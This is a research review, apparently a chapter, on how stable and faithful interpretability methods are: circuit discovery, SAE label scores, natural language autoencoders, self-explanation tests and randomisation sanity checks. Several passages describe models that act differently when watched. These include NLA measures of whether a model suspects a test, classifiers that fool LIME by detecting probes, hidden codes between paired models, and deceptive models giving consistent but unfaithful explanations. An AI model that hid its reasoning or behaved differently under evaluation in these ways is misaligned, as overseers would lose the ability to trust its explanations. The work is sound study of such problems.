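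Mahale answers the objection by testing whether the circuits for indirect objects succeed and fail on the same examples, as interchangeable circuits should. Their agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa near zero for all the circuits together and between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the searches did not simply find different versions of one mechanism.

Low kappa in this test rules out exact interchangeability, but two circuits could still share a mechanism and make different errors. The meaning of kappa also depends on the circuits' size, because accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent across sizes. If a correct answer means preferring the right one of two names, a circuit with 51 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing, and two such circuits would agree only by chance whatever they contained. At 95 per cent accuracy, kappa depends mostly on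 which few examples each circuit gets wrong. Circuits with the same mechanism could fail on different examples, because each leaves out different edges and those edges carry corrupted values.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with one threshold per model, and in the four larger models every circuit retained at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and kept circuits that performed poorly. Repeated searches with one good configuration may find variants of a single mechanism, while searches with a wide range of configurations also find circuits that work differently or barely work.

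If ten searches find ten functionally equivalent sets of edges, a researcher can still say that the model copies words with previous-token and induction heads. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' models, 85 to 100 per cent of that mechanism appeared in all conditions. But the researcher can't say that any one of the ten sets is the only circuit for the task.

Summaries of a circuit can also be more stable than its edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of SAE features to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B, circuits from two samples of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. The vectors average over many features, so replacing a few edges barely changes them.

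A coarser description of a circuit may be stable because it leaves out what is specific to the task. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each prompt and measured how much of it belonged to a common set, the parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6 per cent when the parts were whole attention heads and layers, and 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons. However, the stable sets of heads and layers were much the same for every task. Disabling another task's set reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own set, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

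## Testing explanations written in words

A program can match the edges of two circuits exactly, but sentences are harder to compare. Suppose an NLA describes the same activation three times:

- A: "The model suspects a test."
- B: "The model suspects no test."
- C: "This looks like a staged evaluation."

A and B share four of their six distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.67, but contradict each other. A and C share only "a", an index of 0.1, but mean much the same thing. A tester who compared words would get both pairs wrong.

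### Comparing claims instead of words

A better procedure compares what the descriptions claim:

1. Split each description into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. For each claim in one description, decide whether the other description supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
3. Repeat this in the other direction, because one description may contain everything in the other and more.
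4. Do the same with descriptions of different activations, to find out how much agreement to expect by chance.

For example, one description might be "a history of the Korean court, centred on King Jungjong" and another "a school textbook on Korean kings, mostly about Sejong". The second description supports one of the first's two claims (Korean royal history) and contradicts the other (the main king). The first description supports one of the second's three claims, contradicts another and doesn't mention the third (that the text is a school textbook).

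Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use the same three verdicts to compare NLA descriptions with the text the model was reading. A language model does the grading and has to quote the passage behind every verdict of support or contradiction. Graders make mistakes, so a tester should run the grader several times on the same pair of descriptions. Disagreement between those runs comes from the grader, not the explanation method.

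The fourth step is necessary because vague claims agree with almost anything; "The text is in English" would match most descriptions of English texts. A demanding baseline uses inputs that differ in one important respect. Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" to measure whether descriptions contain specific information. If descriptions of these two sentences agree as much as two descriptions of the same sentence, the descriptions agree only about the shared topic.

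### Automatic labels for SAE features

Labels for SAE features are short, so researchers usually test them by how well they predict when a feature is active. van der Ben and colleagues, whose detection scores had stable averages but unstable rankings, tested three other scores as well:

- **Simulation:** a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation with the real responses.
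- **Detection:** the model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model judges whether marked tokens in a passage are ones that fit the feature.
- **Purity:** the model grades how well passages fit the label, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages are also the ones that activate the feature most.

They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation for each score, using SAEs from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Correlations below 0.5 count as poor and those above 0.75 as good.

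| Change | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| New collection of texts | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| New model writing the labels | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
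| Paraphrased label | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores. For these scores, the ten best features under two different paraphrases overlapped up to about 43 times as much as random choices would, close to the maximum for a pool of about 250 features. Fuzzing failed even this mild test, so it seems to depend on a label's wording as well as its meaning.

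Drawing new examples of a feature's activity from the same texts lowered reliability far more than paraphrasing did. The paraphrase results show that simulation and detection are repeatable when the examples stay the same, so most of the noise must come from the choice of examples. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a detection score with a reliability of 0.18 must be averaged over 14 samples to reach 0.75. The reliability estimates for simulation and purity are below zero, so averaging is unlikely to make those scores reliable.

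Real differences in meaning may explain some of the low reliability across collections of texts. But they are unlikely to explain why scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text.

Standard measures of similarity in meaning between the labels stayed high even when the scores changed substantially. The labels may have been equivalent and only the scores noisy, or the measures may have missed small but important differences, such as the one between "dates in contracts" and "dates in letters". Comparing the claims in the labels would help to tell these possibilities apart.

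The noise matters when researchers use label scores to choose between SAE designs. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent. The main comparison by van der Ben and colleagues favours their conclusion because it compares the sum of four sources of variation in the procedure with only one for the design. Here, though, the choice of examples alone is enough to support that conclusion.

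They recommend first repeating the scoring with several samples, then comparing designs only if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Their study used a single scoring model, one layer per language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the reliability figures may differ in other settings.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

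NLA descriptions are longer than SAE labels and contain many claims, but training doesn't check any of them. It only reduces the squared distance between an activation *h* and the rebuilding model's estimate *ĥ*. Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

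The describing model learns through reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to the closest reconstructions more likely. Training therefore rewards a false description as much as a true one if the rebuilding model can reconstruct the activation equally well from either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when they started with unmodified copies of the language model. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describing model learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the rebuilding model learned to recover the activations from the guesses. After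 the warm start, the two models typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the describing model close to its original style.

Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so if the finished descriptions depend on Claude's guesses, they partly reflect the training procedure. Changing the guesses while keeping the language model and its activations fixed is therefore a fair test of an NLA.

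### Starting from irrelevant or false descriptions

Researchers ran this test in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses. They chose it because Qwen is very unlikely to hold this view. After the warm start, the describing model reliably ended its descriptions with the sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the full run, the sentence had disappeared.

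The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the rebuilding model tell activations apart.

In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each guess, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 per cent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, falling to 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither expressed affection for it, and one referred to Carthage College. The NLA passed both tests, which shows that training can remove material unrelated to the activation.

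The third test used false guesses that were related to the text. The researchers asked Claude to identify what mattered for predicting the next word and then write related nonsense instead. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art form came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude failed to make everything false, and it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

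Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against its text. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody knows what the activation actually contains.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
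| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction scores (0.70 and 0.68) but not the gap in plausibility. If both NLAs wrote similar numbers of claims, the one with the false start could have reproduced at most about a tenth of the other's plausible claims. This difference came from the training procedure, since the model and activations were the same, and the reconstruction scores barely showed it.

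The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible during training. For a text about exercise that broke off at "exer", the normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation exercises, and the other NLA described a book on exercise design. Both correctly reported that the text ended in "exer", but most of their other details were wrong.

The researchers suggest two explanations for how false descriptions can reconstruct activations so well. One is that most of the reconstruction comes from a few true details, especially the last word. They trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, and it still reached 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* supports this explanation with a different model, Qwen3-8B. A rebuilding model given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, explained 64 per cent of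 the variance.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for one kind of text and Japanese pottery for another, the rebuilding model can learn to read each invention as a code for the kind of text it goes with.

The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. It also used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training recipe. Anthropic's own NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did considerably better on plausibility. Anthropic's researchers counted 64 per cent of its claims about themes as true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

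### False claims that help reconstruction

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims the rebuilding model uses. Dingeto took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words destroyed the reconstruction. The general theme therefore seems to carry most of the information.

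The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If specific claims are equally hard to detect, the real share would be about 7 or 8 per cent, which is still small.

Dingeto also found codes in artificial stories and marketplace listings whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the rebuilding model came to rely on false statements. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained rebuilding model, reliance on the coded statements fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while reliance on true statements remained. A code works only for the pair of models that developed it, so this replacement is a useful consistency test for any NLA.

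Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes. The result is evidence against codes in the choice or order of words, but it doesn't rule out codes made of false claims, because a false claim about Portuguese villages remains after translation into French.

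They also deleted single claims from descriptions. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Among false claims, those that fit the text's general topic mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated ones. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a specific source that the text did not contain.

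The evidence on whether training makes false claims more common is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the frequency of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found increases of up to 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and an index of "confabulation", but half of that index measures poor writing, so the correlations don't reflect false claims alone. Different language models, graders and definitions of a false claim could all contribute to the disagreement.

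### Whether repeated claims are truer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers trust a claim more if it appears in descriptions of several tokens. The test compared neighbouring positions, so it doesn't show whether claims that recur in repeated descriptions of a single activation are also more likely to be true.

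How much repetition helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose 30 per cent of an NLA's claims are true, and a true claim has a 60 per cent chance of appearing again in a second description, while a false one has a 10 per cent chance. Then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72 per cent, of the claims that recur are true.

If half of the false claims come from a fixed tendency of the describing model and always recur, the share of true claims among those that recur falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.385), or 32 per cent, which is hardly better than before the check. The sentence about Carthage is an extreme case, because after the warm start it appeared in almost every description and was never true.

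A repeated claim is more informative when compared with other claims of the same kind. When an early version of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted references to languages in the descriptions of five conversations. References to the language the model later switched to appeared repeatedly well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general tendency to mention languages would have produced both kinds of reference.

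Their measure of whether a model suspects a test uses the opposite rule. It flags a conversation if at least one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If 1 per cent of descriptions contained a stray mention, the rule would flag about 40 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Rates on tests must therefore be compared with the rate in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and 16 per cent on a test of destructive behaviour, but less than 1 per cent in real conversations on its chat service.

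The difference shows that stray mentions alone cannot explain the results. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the activation might encode only artificial wording or a benchmark's format, which also differ between tests and real use. The descriptions could then consistently include a belief that the model is being tested, even though the model has no such belief.

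### Describing the activation or reading back the text

A describing model could also produce true and stable claims by reconstructing the text that the language model was reading. These claims would describe the text but not how the language model used it. Retraining the NLA with new seeds cannot detect this, because every run receives activations from the same text and can reconstruct the same words.

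*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared methods that answer questions about activations with an approach that uses only reconstructed text. A model was trained to recover the input text from activations, and a language model then answered the questions from the recovered text alone. This approach usually achieved more than half the performance of the methods that read activations directly, and equalled it on half of the tasks. The scoring looked for an answer in the first 20 tokens, which disadvantaged the longer answers from recovered text.

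Anthropic's NLAs cannot reproduce a long input in full, because their descriptions are shorter than the text. They do copy parts of it, and they can copy more when the describing model receives more information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* measured the longest run of tokens that descriptions shared with the text. This averaged 2.8 tokens for a standard NLA and 11.2 when the NLA received activations from 12 neighbouring positions.

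A tester can test whether a description contains more than the text by keeping the text fixed and changing the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using 12 language models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They gave the models the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied existing NLAs without retraining them.

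At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions included the model's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Reading back the text cannot explain this difference, because the same text led to different words. The result is good evidence that NLAs can recover information that exists only inside a model. It doesn't show that every claim in a description comes from such information, and a single word that training has made important may be easier to detect than a line of reasoning.

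The result for Qwen3-8B is less clear-cut. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it guessed an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. The descriptions therefore provided information that the model could not readily report. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essays alone, so the information was in the text.

### Attempts to reduce false claims

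The most direct remedy is to reward true claims and penalise false ones. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a short final phase of training that does this, using a language model to check descriptions against the text and its likely continuations. This made verifiable claims substantially more accurate. It also reduced sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but the other tests showed no clear harm.

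When the researchers applied the same kind of reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme at a university, the standard NLA named several wrong universities, while the NLA with the additional reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Vague descriptions contain fewer errors and agree with each other more easily, so an apparent gain in both accuracy and stability may mean only that the descriptions contain less information.

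Rewarding agreement with the text could also encourage the describing model to repeat the text. Lek and colleagues avoid this by changing the reconstruction objective instead. They argue that the standard objective ignores useful information. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but the rebuilding model's best single guess is still zero, because left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. The describing model therefore gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

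The Flow-NLA method gives the rebuilding model a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the model can use the word "horizontal" in the description to identify the original as "right". The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Language model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
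|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Another language model could still identify properties of the text, such as its topic, from Flow-NLA descriptions about as accurately as from standard ones, so the improvement is unlikely to come from vagueness alone. But most claims were still unsupported, and a higher share of supported claims doesn't show that descriptions of the model's reasoning are true. Lek and colleagues also note other differences between the training runs, so the new objective may not explain the whole improvement.

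Dingeto instead changes the language model itself, using additional training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated these facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, new NLAs stated the chosen content correctly only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with near zero without the additional training. Developers must choose the facts in advance, and the explanations describe the modified model, not the original.

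*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model reconstructs a text from the activation without access to the question, so the question's wording can't influence the reconstruction. Another model then answers from that text. However, because the method is designed to reconstruct text, a correct answer doesn't by itself show what the language model did with that text.

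Seed variation makes some of these remedies difficult to compare. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether descriptions reveal that a model knows it has invented a fact, but does not use this test to compare NLA designs because the results varied too much between seeds. Retraining an NLA with a different seed would probably change its detection rate noticeably.

### A model's account of its own answer

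A tester can ask a language model several times why it gave an answer, reword the question, and compare the claims in the replies. Agreement shows that the model's account is consistent, but the model may give the same wrong reason every time.

Some tests go further by changing the input or the explanation and observing the effect on the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) review several of these tests in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. A faithful explanation could fail any of them.

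| What the tester does | Supposed sign of an unfaithful explanation | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adds words that change the answer | The new explanation doesn't mention them | The words led the model to rely on another part of the input |
| Turns the explanation into a new input | The answer changes | The new input lacks context that the reason depended on |
| Suggests a wrong answer | The model adopts it without mentioning the suggestion | The model did not recognise the suggestion as an influence |
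| Inserts a mistake into the model's written reasoning | The answer stays the same | The model can answer without the written reasoning |

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine the process that produced them. A model might use one set of internal pathways to choose an answer and another to write a convincing explanation. Its outputs could then be consistent even though the explanation doesn't describe how it chose the answer. A deceptive model could also produce consistent outputs this way. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

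The argument is strong for claims about internal reasoning, such as "I compared the two dates first", but weaker for claims about which inputs mattered. If a model says that a suggestion did not affect its answer, but removing the suggestion reliably changes the answer, researchers can tell that the claim is false without looking inside the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared the existing tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, and found that the tests gave different results for the same models and data. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single test to measure faithfulness. Some of the tests may still detect unfaithful explanations, since each checks for a different kind of failure.

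Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the inputs behind an answer with the inputs behind its explanation. It calculates a Shapley value *φ* for each input token and converts it into a share of the total:

*r*ⱼ = *φ*ⱼ / Σ|*φ*ᵢ|

It does this for the answer and for every token of the explanation, then averages the sizes of the shares across the explanation's tokens. Suppose three words of an email have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer. An explanation with average shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would be fairly consistent with the answer, but one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would not.

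CC-SHAP needs no edited inputs, and it examines more closely than the other tests how outputs depend on inputs. But the same words can contribute to an answer and its explanation for different reasons, and SHAP values can change with the seed used to compute them. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency and only a small step towards measuring faithfulness. Chat models scored higher on self-consistency than their base models. The experiments did not show whether model size affects self-consistency.

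The more recent *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* builds test cases where the influence of an input is known. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, they counted it as not influenced. They kept only questions where at least four of five repeated answers agreed, which left 438 cases of each kind.

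The researchers used these cases to test NLA descriptions, but the cases would work equally well for testing a model's own explanations. Those explanations should name the mark as a cause in the influenced cases and not in the others. This is a better test than checking whether the model mentions the mark, because a model that always named the mark as a cause would be right in only half of the cases.

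Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two further problems with asking a model about its reasoning afterwards. The model can draw conclusions from the whole conversation that it had not drawn when it answered, and the tester has to rely on it to report honestly. The researchers suggest that NLAs may suffer less from both problems, because the describing model sees a single activation and learns to preserve its contents. They acknowledge that the describing model could still infer things that the activation does not contain.

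The wording of a question can affect the results even when a separate model reads the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models to answer questions about activations and found that simple rewordings changed the models' test scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. In one test, they replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The second question suggests an answer, so a tester who compares replies across wordings should also include neutral questions and ones that suggest the opposite reason.

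## Finding explanations that are stable but wrong

Suppose deleting the word "refund" from an email would lower the probability a model assigns to "billing" by 0.2, so the word's true importance is 0.2. Two attribution methods each estimate this importance three times with different seeds.

| Method | Three runs | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.00007 | 0.36 |
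| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the runs and the truth. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the average run and the truth, and the variance is the average squared distance of the runs from their average. Method A's runs agree with each other much more closely than method B's, but method A's error is about 54 times as large.

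A stability test measures only variance, so it can't detect an error that method A repeats on every run. Averaging a thousand runs would keep that error and give a very precise estimate of 0.80.

### Where stable errors come from

Some explanation methods barely depend on the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no model at all and outlines the bird in a photograph the same way every time. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, so a person could easily mistake it for an explanation of why a classifier answered "bird".

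Other errors come from parts of the setup that a new seed usually leaves unchanged, such as the training objective, the texts and the model that writes the labels. For example, an NLA that started from false descriptions kept making false claims even though it reconstructed activations well.

A fixed rule for breaking ties can also create agreement. When two connections are interchangeable, the one ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests them, so software that always uses the same order will always report the same connection.

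Finally, someone can build a model to mislead the explanation method. When LIME randomly alters a loan applicant's record, many of the altered records look unlike any real applicant's, and a model can learn to recognise them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an artificial one, so LIME's explanations showed only the harmless rule. A new seed produces new artificial records, but the classifier can recognise those too, so the false explanation persists. Comparing the model's decisions on real cases could still reveal the discrimination. Researchers have also proposed explanation methods that are harder to fool, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

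### When many explanations fit equally well

A tie between explanations may involve far more than two candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted them in a network trained to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including:

- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, a circuit had 536 readings that were consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

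The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. To test a match, they used interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another. Suppose the first algorithm above runs on the inputs (1, 0). Its intermediate value "*A* and *B*" is 0, and the output is 1. On the inputs (1, 1), that intermediate value is 1. Copying the 1 into the first run should change the output to 0. If certain neurons store "*A* and *B*", copying their activations between the same two runs should have the same effect on the network.

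A match is perfect if the algorithm and the network agree after every such swap. The researchers tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The causal tests therefore supported two different accounts of how one small network computes XOR, and repeating the tests could not have distinguished between them.

In networks trained on single logic gates, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further.

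These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect on the output, and a network may contain the same algorithm in two places. But explanations that attribute different algorithms to the network still conflict.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers, but they had made those layers only three neurons wide. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should show why.

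An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful for predicting or controlling a network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. But an explanation's usefulness doesn't support the claim that the network first computes "*A* or *B*", since another explanation that passed the same tests may contradict it. A search that always returned the same one of the 85 circuits would be perfectly stable, but its stability wouldn't be evidence for that claim either.

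### Randomising the model's weights

A tester can check whether an explanation method depends on the model by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and running the method again. The explanation should change, whereas in a consistency test it should stay the same. If it doesn't change, it cannot be describing anything the model learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat-map from the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, did not change at any stage. Guided backpropagation had passed the constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, so a method can pass a consistency test while depending very little on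 the model.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began, but only when the comparison included their plus and minus signs. The bird's outline remained visible in the maps for many stages, because both methods multiply a quantity from the model by the pixel values, and the image remains visible even when the model's contribution is random.

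A second experiment used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of the digit.

A main defense of these methods is that the correct maps for trained and random networks could look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but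 only the relevant one for the trained network.

This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a model has learned, so it is not equivalent to an edge detector. But a user still can't tell from the method's map of an ordinary photograph whether the model has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if a pixel has no effect on those lower layers, it cannot affect the output either. A faithful explanation should then give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomised layers. In ResNet-34, another image classifier, the class scores before and after the researchers randomised a single layer were clearly correlated.

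A method can provably do extremely well on the randomisation test by producing unrelated noise, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. In an experiment that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation predicted that effect better than the gradient did, although the gradient had done better on the randomisation test.

These are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But intact lower layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar in the final stage of the original experiment, when every layer was random. A tester can also randomise layers from the bottom up, one of several variants that DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists.

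A method that returned different random scores on every run would pass the randomisation test but fail a rerun with a new seed. Using both tests therefore catches errors that one test alone would miss. A deterministic method whose scores resemble noise could still pass both.

### SAEs trained on random language models

The same control works for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had another language model label 100 features from each SAE, then scored how well the labels identified the text that activated each feature.

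In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random models were similar. In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that much of the score depends on each word having a consistent vector, which random layers can preserve.

The random models' features were simpler. One responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. This spread increased in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. Some features in the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate labels.

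The labels of the random models' features may have been correct, since a random network carries information about which word it has received, and an SAE may capture this accurately. A high average label score is therefore not evidence that the SAE found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues state that their result does not show that SAEs fail on trained models.

The control also can't identify which features of a trained model reflect learning, because it compares average scores. Earlier work found clearer differences between trained and random versions of one-layer language models and models of chess games, so the result may depend on the model and the data.

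### Comparing with a random explanation method

Instead of randomising the model, a tester can randomise part of the explanation method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and never changes. Training affects only when the feature is active.
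- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which activations each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the feature's direction.

The table gives results for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept; guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures how well changing feature strengths alters one fact without affecting others.

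| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for the quality of its feature labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

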